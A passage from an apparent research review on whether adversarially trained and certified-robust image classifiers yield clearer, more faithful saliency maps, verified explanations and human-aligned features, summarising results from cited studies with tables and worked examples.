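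The evidence has several weaknesses. The networks are small, with at most 200,000 weights in the main comparison, and their designs differ because they come from public collections. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary, COLT and CROWN-IBP networks of the same design and saw the same pattern, but only on MNIST. They judged the maps by eye, on a selection of images, and did not measure how much of each map fell on the background.

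They count every background pixel as irrelevant, which is doubtful for handwritten digits. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "2" whose dark central pixels matter because turning them white could make it an "8". A network that ignores such pixels has a cleaner map but misses useful evidence.

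The formula for the maps may also favour certified networks. If a neuron stays active throughout the ball and depends linearly on the pixels, a larger radius moves its upper and lower limits apart by equal amounts. The midpoint doesn't change, so the map is blank even if the neuron depends strongly on the pixels. A pixel shows up only if it affects the feature through a ReLU that could be either on or off within the ball. Müller and colleagues found that IBP training leaves few such ReLUs, while adversarial training leaves many. If the published maps follow the formula exactly, some pixels could be missing from the CROWN-IBP maps because of how the maps were drawn. Averaging ordinary gradients over the ball, which Banerjee and colleagues suggest for verifiers without gradients of their own, would avoid this problem.

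### How many features a proof needs

The number of features in a sufficient set is easier to measure than the clarity of a map. The table compares ProFIt with pruning in random order. Its last column gives the share of proofs for which ProFIt found a sufficient set of five or fewer features.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Images proved, of 500 | Mean features, random order | Mean features, ProFIt | Five or fewer (%) |
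|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | Ordinary | 459 | 20.31 | 1.96 | 98 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | Adversarial | 415 | 93.29 | 6.02 | 76 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | COLT | 480 | 14.45 | 3.46 | 84 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | CROWN-IBP | 482 | 9.51 | 6.16 | 50 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 191 | 162.39 | 3.29 | 69 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | COLT | 281 | 29.57 | 3.16 | 85 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 473 | 10.09 | 6.23 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | Ordinary | 277 | 30.36 | 11.12 | 46 |
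| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | Adversarial | 298 | 31.22 | 9.74 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | COLT | 267 | 30.10 | 9.03 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 265 | 7.96 | 5.30 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 173 | 39.57 | 6.19 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | COLT | 229 | 34.64 | 7.76 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 206 | 9.41 | 5.10 | 68 |

On MNIST at 0.02, proofs for the ordinary network need the fewest features and proofs for the CROWN-IBP network need the most. On CIFAR-10 at 0.2/255, the order is reversed, so robust training does not consistently make proofs simpler. A short proof can also be hard to interpret. Proofs for the ordinary MNIST network need only two features on average, but that network has the noisier maps.

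Even on CIFAR-10, the advantage of CROWN-IBP is smaller than it looks from the averages. The share of proofs with five features or fewer is nearly the same for COLT networks (64%) and CROWN-IBP networks (65%). The difference in their averages comes mostly from COLT's longer proofs.

Pruning the CROWN-IBP networks in random order leaves only 8 to 10 features (see the random-order column), not many more than the 5 or 6 that ProFIt leaves. The gap is much larger in the other networks. This is probably because few neurons in this layer are ever active in a CROWN-IBP network, and neurons that are always zero are not counted. This fits the finding by Mao and colleagues that certified training leaves fewer neurons active than adversarial training.

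Each average covers only the images for which that network's proof succeeded. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the average fell from 6.02 to 3.29 when the radius rose from 0.02 to 0.1, although robustness should be harder to prove at a larger radius. The number of successful proofs fell from 415 to 191, so the average at 0.1 probably covers mostly easy images. The CROWN-IBP network still had 473 successful proofs at that radius, including many on harder images, which could raise its average.

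### Images that smoothed classifiers produce

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee without constraining the weights, so it can separate robustness from regularisation. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet photographs with added noise, then smoothed it at a noise level σ of 0.5. They then chose a target class at random and changed a photograph step by step to raise that class's average score over noisy copies of the photograph. Each step followed the gradient averaged over 20 copies.

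The changed photographs came to resemble the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks. The same procedure on an ordinary network only made the photographs look grainy. The images show which patterns the classifier associates with a class, but they are far outside the region that any certificate covers. Their ℓ2 distance from the original photographs was up to 40, while certified radii at this noise level are usually below 2.

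Kaur and colleagues also generated images from random starting points. These had recognisable parts but often made no sense as a whole. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the procedure scattered features of the target class across the image, while at σ = 1.0 it tended to produce a single object. The noise level is the constraint in smoothing, so the more heavily constrained classifier produced the more coherent images. CROWN-IBP's maps suggest the opposite for interval bounds.

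Kaur and colleagues judged these results by looking at the pictures. They maximised the average of the raw scores because it gave more convincing images than the smoothed classifier's own loss, so the pictures show the method at its best. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from robustness. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image makes saliency maps clearer for ordinary networks too, and training on noisy images may change what the network learns. Comparing the averaged gradients of networks trained with and without noise would help to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training.

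### Lipschitz networks and optimal transport

Serrurier and colleagues report the clearest quantitative results for a provably robust design. Their networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and are trained with a loss from optimal transport. For two classes of images, such as ships and dogs, an optimal transport plan pairs ships with dogs so that the average distance between paired images is as small as possible.

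With label y = 1 for ships and −1 for dogs, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dogs}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ships}}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m - y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms raise the average score of ships above that of dogs. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises images that score on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than the margin m. A network with a constant of 1 cannot change its score faster than the image changes, so without the last term, the gap between the two averages cannot exceed the average distance between partners. The best possible function reaches this limit, by a classical theorem.

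For the scores of two partners to differ by the full distance between them, the score must rise at the maximum rate all the way along the path from one to the other. Suppose a dog is at position 0 on a line and a ship is at position 3. The best score is f(x) = x − 1.5, which gives −1.5 for the dog and 1.5 for the ship, a gap of 3. The slope is 1 everywhere between them, so the gradient at the ship lies along the path to the dog. The ship's score of 1.5 is also its exact distance from the decision boundary at x = 1.5.

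Serrurier and colleagues prove that both properties hold in general for the function that minimises their full loss. At almost every image x, moving against or along the gradient, depending on the class, leads to the image's partner. If the two classes are separate and the margin is small enough, the point

$$x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

lies on the decision boundary and is the nearest adversarial example. The distance to it is |f(x)|, so the certified radius is as large as it can be. An attack on such a network is therefore the first part of a path to a real image of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual explanation.

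The proofs apply to the ideal function, which a trained network only approximates. A straight path between two photographs also passes through blends of the two, which may not look realistic. Partners can also differ in background, so if ships at sea are partnered with dogs on grass, the gradient will include the change from water to grass.

Following the gradient turned a handwritten 0 into a 5, opened mouths in portraits and made hair blond. The maps suggested that a network that tells cats from dogs relied mainly on eye colour and nose size. The counterfactuals were less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport plan for each pair of its 1,000 classes.

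Serrurier and colleagues also scored the saliency maps on fidelity and instability. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a group of pixels and the drop in the network's score after random noise replaces those pixels. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, so lower is better. The ordinary networks had similar designs to the robust ones.

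| Dataset | Fidelity, transport loss | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, transport loss | Instability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache or not) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The transport networks do better throughout, but a correlation of 0.24 is still weak and the difference in fidelity on cats and dogs is very small. Most other explanation methods also improved, but Grad-CAM, which builds heat maps from a late layer of the network, had lower fidelity on the ImageNet transport network than on the ordinary one. Simple saliency maps on the transport networks also came close to those averaged over noisy copies.

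Serrurier and colleagues compared their networks' saliency maps with ClickMe, a collection of human importance maps for about 200,000 ImageNet images. They measured the match by rank correlation, scaled by how well people agree with one another. Their networks matched the human maps better than any of more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained specifically to match human maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents this as an advantage of constraining a network, since the training needs no human maps, which are laborious to collect.

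This is better evidence than a few hand-picked pictures, and it comes from full-size photographs. The transport network was moderately less accurate than the ordinary one. On ImageNet it reached 67%, or 70% with twice as many weights, against 75% for the ordinary network. On cats and dogs it reached 96%, against 98%. It also took three to six times as long to train.

It is less clear that provable robustness causes the match. The transport networks differ from the ordinary ones in loss, activation function and Lipschitz constant, and in the theory, the gradient's direction results from the loss and the constant together. An earlier study that Serrurier and colleagues cite found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks without this loss, so the constant may help by itself. However, a network with a constant of 1 can still have very small certified radii, and nobody has shown that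 a network with larger radii would match human maps equally well.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A saliency map carries no guarantee, but a verified explanation does. It is a set of pixels A such that the network's answer provably stays the same as long as those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most ε:

$$x'_A = x_A \;\text{ and }\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the answer on } x' \text{ equals the answer on } x$$

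Earlier logic-based definitions let the other pixels take any value. *VeriX* (2022) brought the version with a radius to image classifiers. The set of all pixels always qualifies, so the aim is a minimal set, which would no longer qualify if any pixel were removed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the view that smaller sets are more meaningful as common.

The basic algorithm goes through the pixels one at a time and keeps a set of pixels that may change. For each pixel, a verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same even if this pixel may change along with those already in the set. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm adds the pixel to the set. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

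The explanation depends on the order in which pixels are freed. Suppose the lead is 2.5, and changes to pixels a, b and c can independently lower it by at most 2, 1.5 and 0.6. Freeing c and b first uses up 2.1 of the lead, which leaves a as the explanation. Freeing a first uses up 2, after which neither b nor c can be freed, so the explanation is b and c. Both sets are minimal, but one is twice as large. Finding the smallest set takes too much computation, so Wu and colleagues use bounds such as IBP to estimate how much each pixel can lower the correct class's score, and try to free the least influential pixels first. This reduced the average explanation on a set of traffic signs from 569 pixels to 355.

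In the one experiment that compares training methods directly, robust training made these explanations smaller. Wu and colleagues trained two small networks of the same design on MNIST, one normally and one adversarially, and computed explanations at a radius of 0.05. On correctly classified images, the average explanation contained 177.20 of the 784 pixels for the normally trained network and 128.22 for the adversarially trained one, a reduction of 28%. Natural accuracy was almost the same, at 93.76% and 92.85%.

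Those averages exclude images on which the network is provably robust to changes in all the pixels. Such images made up 4% of the total for the ordinary network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. Their explanation is the empty set, because no pixels need to be fixed. Counting them as zero would lower the averages to about 170 for the ordinary network and 61 for the adversarially trained one, which is 64% lower.

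The empty set also shows why size is a poor measure of interpretability. A verified explanation shrinks whenever the network tolerates more change, and it is empty if the network is provably robust on the whole ball. Saying that robust networks have smaller verified explanations therefore largely restates that they are robust. Wu and colleagues think the explanations are smaller because the network has learned which pixels carry the key information, but the sizes alone can't show this.

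The classifier from the previous section, which labels images as ships by their average blue value, shows the difference. On a typical ship image, its margin is 0.10. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.2 can't change the answer by altering fewer than half the pixels. Any set of just over half the pixels is therefore an explanation, even one that leaves out the ship. At 8/255, the attacker can't change the answer even by altering every pixel, so the explanation is empty, although the classifier still responds only to blue and does not detect ships.

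Explanation size indicates how secure an answer is. Wu and colleagues found that explanations were larger for misclassified digits than for correct ones, and larger still for attacked images. They were also unusually large when a digit classifier received photographs or traffic signs. Wu and colleagues leave the question of whether people find small explanations more useful to future work.

### Networks with lighter constraints

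CROWN-IBP is an old method with strong interval constraints, so its missing pixels may not be typical of newer certified networks. If over-regularisation removes parts of the object, methods such as SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP should keep more of them. The only direct evidence on this is a few maps of SABR networks from Banerjee and colleagues. The map of the CIFAR-10 network's top feature highlighted meaningful parts of the object and left out the background, but the MNIST map did not look meaningful to people. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the MNIST network was over-regularised to reach high certified accuracy.

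That suspicion is plausible. Mao and colleagues describe the common criticism that interval bounds regularise more strongly as the radius grows, and the usual radii for MNIST are several times larger than those for CIFAR-10. SABR can also be nearly as restrictive as IBP, depending on the size of its box, which Kaulen and colleagues found strongly controls the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. But the two SABR networks differ in dataset, radius and design, so the maps cannot show that regularisation caused the difference.

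*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tests verified explanations on seven-layer networks with about 230,000 ReLUs. These networks were trained with a mixture of attack loss and interval loss, a family of methods that includes MTL-IBP. On MNIST at a radius of 0.25, the usual kind of explanation took four hours per image and contained 452 pixels on average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it took seven hours and contained 731 pixels.

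Most of that size could come from the verifier's time limit. The verifier had 60 seconds for each attempt and never found a changed image that altered the answer, so every pixel in these explanations was there because time ran out. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore divide the pixels into three groups: those that are provably safe to change, those that are undecided, and decisive pixels, which lead to a different answer when they change together with the first two groups. Letting the undecided pixels change too makes such counterexamples much easier to find. On MNIST, this version took 74 minutes per image and found 207 decisive pixels and 249 undecided ones. In one example, the decisive pixels showed a recognisable way of turning one digit into another.

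These explanations are much larger than the average of 83 pixels that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban report for a small, ordinarily trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.2. This difference does not show that certified training makes explanations larger, because the radii and designs differ, and the small network had an ℓ1 penalty and was far easier to verify. The averages for the seven-layer networks also cover only three images per dataset.

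De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban list the effect of training methods on verified explanations as a question for future work. No study appears to compare saliency maps, proof features or internal features across SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP networks of the same design, so the effect of lighter regularisation on interpretability is almost untested. A controlled test would be straightforward, because researchers can vary the interval constraint through SABR's box size or MTL-IBP's weight α while keeping the architecture, data and radius the same.

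## Whether clearer-looking explanations are truer or more useful

A saliency map can look convincing and still fail three tests. The map is faithful if changing the pixels it marks affects the network's answer more than changing other pixels would. It localises the object if the marked pixels lie on the thing a person would name. It is useful if seeing such maps helps people predict the network's answers. Nearly all the robust networks that researchers have tested this way are adversarially trained, not provably robust.

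### A map that copies the photograph

Take again the classifier that labels an image "ship" if its average blue value is above 0.55, and whose saliency map is uniformly blue. Let its score for "ship" be the average blue value minus 0.55, and its score for "no ship" be zero. Now add the same term to both scores:

$$\frac{c}{2}\sum_j x_j^2$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of pixel j and c is a large constant. The new term changes both class scores by the same amount, so every prediction stays the same. But its gradient at pixel j is $c\,x_j$, so the gradient map of the ship score now looks almost exactly like the photograph.

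Anyone who judges maps by eye would like this one. It may also pass the localisation test, if a white hull stands out against dark water. But it is not faithful, because the classifier's decision depends only on the amount of blue in the image, not on the shape of the hull. The map would also make people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, since they would wrongly expect it to reject a photograph of open sea.

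Some real methods have a similar flaw. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) point out in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older ways of drawing heat maps, give sharp pictures because they partly reconstruct the input. They therefore wanted a numerical test of whether the clearer gradients of robust networks are also more accurate. They used the gradient of the loss, which does not change when the same term is added to all the scores.

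### Removing the marked pixels

Kim and colleagues first looked at why the gradients are clearer. They altered images to attack networks, then passed each altered image through a generative model that compresses it and rebuilds it as a realistic image. The distance between the two versions indicates how far the attack moved the image away from realistic ones. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance was smaller for attacks on adversarially trained networks than for attacks on ordinary ones, and training against stronger attacks reduced it further.

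They suggest that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little, so the shortest way across it leads away from realistic images, and that adversarial training removes this tilt. Results for two clouds of points in a plane matched their expectations, but the explanation remains a conjecture for image networks.

For the numerical test, Kim and colleagues used remove and retrain (ROAR), which replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with a constant value in every CIFAR-10 image, then trains new networks on the altered images. If the map found the important pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate. Keep and retrain (KAR) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so with a good map, accuracy should fall only slightly. They replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, trained three networks each time, and compared the results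 with those of a random ranking.

Gradients scored better on both tests when the original network had trained against stronger attacks. The one exception was the KAR score for the plain gradient of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave higher scores than the gradient alone.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes gradients reflect a network's internal representation better. ROAR is weak evidence for this, because it measures the accuracy of new networks rather than the original one. Suppose a network recognises ships by a photographer's watermark. A faithful map marks the watermark, but a new network trained without it can learn to recognise hulls, so accuracy hardly falls and the map gets a poor score. ROAR gives high scores to maps that mark pixels with information about the class, whether or not the original network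 used them. The outline of an object usually contains such information.

A test on the original network avoids this problem. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used a measure called ROAD, which is high if a network's accuracy drops quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed. For each dataset, they averaged it over 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. Integrated gradients, the second method in the table, averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

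| Dataset | Gradient, ordinary network | Gradient, adversarially trained | Integrated gradients, ordinary network | Integrated gradients, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training raised faithfulness in three of the six comparisons and lowered it slightly in two. For the plain gradient, whose appearance changes most strikingly, faithfulness rose only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly.

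### Does clarity cost accuracy?

Kim and colleagues also found that ROAR and KAR scores on CIFAR-10 fell almost steadily as natural accuracy rose. This trade-off was milder on ROAR for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and milder on KAR for those trained against ℓ∞ attacks. But the networks differed only in the attack used in training. Training against a stronger attack lowers accuracy and raises the scores, so the trade-off may come from this training method rather than from clear gradients themselves.

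Other results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be avoided, at least in part. Aggarwal and colleagues aligned the gradients of a CIFAR-10 network by training at one brightness level, with no loss of natural accuracy. AdvProp, a method that trains on ordinary and attacked images together, also improves gradient maps. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) reports that an AdvProp network had 77.3% natural accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network of the same design and 56.3% for an adversarially trained one. The highest-ranked pixel of the AdvProp network's gradient map lay on the object in 75.6% of images, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary network and 86.2% for the adversarially trained one.

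Accuracy results are similar for medical images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of diagnostic performance when the network rescales its activity separately for real and attacked images, as AdvProp does.

### Marking the object

Nourelahi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of explanation methods on robust networks. They tested nine methods on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional designs, and on two AdvProp networks. The test images were 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions of a design classified correctly.

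Two of their measures test localisation. The pointing game counts a map as correct if its highest-ranked pixel is inside a box a person drew around the object. The box test draws a box from the map and counts the map as correct if the overlap with the person's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table gives the percentage of correct maps for ResNet-50.

| Method | How it ranks pixels | Pointing, ordinary | Pointing, robust | Box, ordinary | Box, robust |
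|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score | 64.50 | 86.15 | 36.45 | 54.05 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged along a path | 72.30 | 86.65 | 40.55 | 51.35 |
| SHAP | Effect of a pixel in many combinations | 74.05 | 87.35 | 36.25 | 52.15 |
| CAM | Weighted activity of a late layer | 92.00 | 91.95 | 65.80 | 67.10 |
| GradCAM | The same, with weights from gradients | 91.95 | 91.95 | 66.10 | 67.15 |
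| RISE | Score when random parts are hidden | 93.20 | 92.05 | 52.60 | 65.75 |
| LIME | The same, with whole patches hidden | 81.05 | 78.80 | 45.50 | 46.95 |
| Meaningful perturbation | Smallest blur that lowers the score | 72.70 | 63.95 | 33.45 | 30.85 |
| Extremal perturbation | Refined version with regions of set sizes | 91.25 | 90.15 | 58.00 | 57.90 |

The robust network has a large advantage on the three methods built on pixel gradients. Over all five designs, Nourelahi and colleagues found a significant difference for that group but not for the methods that use a late layer or hide parts of the image. However, the robust version of AlexNet, the oldest design, did worse with two of the gradient methods, integrated gradients and SHAP. Among the other methods, RISE was an exception, with robust networks doing better on its box test in all five designs.

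Robustness therefore improves gradient maps, a weak kind of map, more than it improves the best kind available. GradCAM on the ordinary ResNet-50 localises objects better than any gradient map of the robust version, and the ordinary network is 20 points more accurate. Someone who only needs to find the object has little reason to choose the robust network.

Localisation is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Nourelahi and colleagues mention that a blob in the middle of the picture passes the box test on about 52% of ImageNet photographs, although it contains no information about any network. Partly for this reason, they left out photographs in which the object fills more than half the frame. A faithful map would fail the test if the network recognised ships by the water.

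Their other two measures, deletion and insertion, were meant to test faithfulness. Deletion blanks the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the network's confidence, with a smaller area being better. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Robust networks scored better on deletion and ordinary networks on insertion, for every group of methods.

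This contradiction comes from differences in the networks' confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. If confidence falls in a straight line to zero as pixels disappear, the area under the line is 0.45 when it starts at 0.9 and 0.25 when it starts at 0.5, even if the two maps are identical. The less confident network therefore gets a lower score on both measures, which is better on deletion but worse on insertion. Across the networks, average confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with the deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either measure to compare networks whose confidence differs, which rules out using them for most comparisons of robust and ordinary networks.

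### What people think of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students didn't know which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. A third network had adversarial training and an extra layer that slightly blurs its internal activity.

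| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as clearest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27 |
| Adversarially trained, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58 |

Trust ratings rose by a full point, even though adversarial training had lowered natural accuracy by about ten points on both datasets and the faithfulness of the maps had hardly changed. The ratings are good evidence that people find the maps of robust networks more convincing, but given the accuracy and faithfulness results, the extra trust was not well founded. Some students described the maps from adversarially trained networks as sharper but incomplete.

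People may also mistake consistency for truth. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that robust training made explanations more consistent on data from 15,000 students in six courses. Its interviews with 20 learning scientists covered how much inconsistency erodes trust, but not whether the explanations were correct.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that robustness and stable maps are mathematically connected. In some methods, including CAM, the values in a class's map add up to that class's score. If the correct class leads another class by 4, an attack that switches the prediction to that class must remove the lead, so the two classes' maps must change by at least 4 in total. Keeping the maps from changing that much therefore prevents the attack.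 The networks that Boopathy and colleagues trained to keep their maps stable were robust and did especially well against large attacks.

But a stable map can still be wrong. The map that copies the photograph is extremely stable, since it changes only as much as the photograph does. Stability also depends on how it is measured. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made maps more stable under random noise but less stable relative to the change in the network's scores, in all six comparisons. The second result may be partly because a robust network's scores change less.

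### Robustness and human-like vision

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that robust networks see as people do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* on 144 vision models, using 105 benchmarks that compare models with recordings from the visual cortex, with human behaviour, or with engineering targets such as accuracy on distorted images. They then attacked each model at three small radii, chosen to spread out the models' accuracies. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each average benchmark score explains (R²).

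| Average score | Radius 0.25/255 | Radius 0.5/255 | Radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to visual cortex | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% (not significant) |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Engineering tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% (not significant) |

The highest figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.44, and it concerns engineering tasks, not similarity to people. Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness. Models that responded to natural textures more like area V2 of the visual cortex were more robust, as were models that classified by shape when shape and texture disagreed. Models that were more similar to brain scans (fMRI) tended to be less robust. With 105 benchmarks and three radii, about 16 correlations would look significant by chance, so the individual findings need confirmation.

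Experiments with people give a clearer result. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from noise and adjusted it until a network's activity at one layer matched its activity for a real photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. Images matched at the late layers of ordinary networks were almost unrecognisable. Experiments with 20 participants each found that images matched using adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help. The same pattern appeared in networks that recognise spoken words.

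However, more robust models did not clearly produce more recognisable images. Across 26 visual models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.6, so a moderate relation is still possible.

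Feather and colleagues also compared two networks with similar robustness, one of which produced much more recognisable images. This comparison may be weaker than it seems, because the other network's robustness may be overstated. That network had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, called VOne, and Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOne models from their study because gradient-based attacks don't work properly on them.

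In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues reported a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched an image generator for pictures that one robust ImageNet network confidently placed in one class and another robust network in a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures. The four networks tested agreed with the participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

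When two networks disagree, exactly one of them matches a person's choice, so the four figures had to average 50%. The finding is that all four were close to 50%. A network that drew its boundaries where people do would have scored about 86% and lowered the others' scores. Agreement stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten participants gave the same answer.

Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in the search, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The comparison is still somewhat biased against the networks, because the search picked images on which robust networks disagree, not images on which people disagree. Among the 17, networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree more closely with participants.

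Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so their figures can't show whether adversarial training helped. They cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people mostly agreed with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore probably moves networks towards human categories but leaves them well short. The shortfall is unsurprising, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to the training images.

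### Predicting what a network will do

The largest experiment with people tested whether they could predict the activity of single units inside a network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) covered 767 units in nine networks, including an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with more than 1,900 participants. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs activates it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

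The example images were either real photographs or synthetic pictures made by following the gradient. With synthetic pictures, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet, a 2014 design. With real photographs, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Real photographs were far more helpful than synthetic pictures, even for the robust network.

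If robustness had made the units simpler to understand, people should have done clearly better with real photographs too. Robustness seems mostly to improve the pictures that gradients produce, which matches Nourelahi and colleagues' results on saliency maps. The test was also easy, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs with two other networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions, people did much worse, and with synthetic pictures they were close to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues did not run this harder test on the robust network.

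*Sparks of Explainability* describes an experiment suited to testing how well people can predict a network's answer, rather than the behaviour of a single unit. Participants study a classifier's decisions over three short training sessions, some of them with explanations, and after each session they try to predict its decisions on new images. One such experiment had 242 participants. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting than no explanations, so a clear map that misrepresents the decision could do harm.

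No published experiment appears to have used this design to compare robust and ordinary networks, so the claim that robustness makes explanations more useful in this sense is untested. The study by Reznik and colleagues suggests that explanations could help, because on its images, a person who assumed that a robust network would give the same answer as them would be right only about two thirds of the time.

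For adversarially trained image networks, the evidence supports clearer gradients, better localisation by gradient maps and, less firmly, greater faithfulness. These findings may not extend to other data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that, outside image classification, robust features need not match anything people can perceive, and that in that case adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations. There is even less evidence for provably robust networks. Serrurier and colleagues measured faithfulness and agreement with human importance maps for their 1-Lipschitz networks, but nobody seems to have tested whether explanations help people predict a certified network's answers.

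## Whether the inside of a robust network is easier to take apart

Saliency maps and prediction tests concern a network's inputs and outputs, while the two remaining meanings of "interpretable", separable features and small circuits, concern what happens in between. Researchers have compared both properties in ordinary and robust networks, using artificial networks small enough to measure exactly, image classifiers and one language model. All the robust networks in these studies had adversarial training and none was certified, so the results are not direct evidence about provable robustness.

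### How tiny interferences add up

The argument that links superposition to adversarial examples comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x through a narrow layer h and then rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column $w_i$ of W is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer. The rebuilt value of a feature depends on its own input, but also on every feature whose direction overlaps with it:

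$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

Suppose the layer has 20 dimensions and holds 100 features, each with a direction of length 1. At most 20 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap. The root-mean-square overlap between pairs is at least 0.2, however the directions are arranged.

A network with 100 features might have one for wheels that overlaps by +0.2 or −0.2 with each of the other 99. If an input has no wheel in it and one other feature is active at a strength of 1, that feature raises the wheel reading by at most 0.2, and a bias of −0.2 cancels this. Few features are active at once on normal inputs, so the wheel feature rarely activates by mistake.

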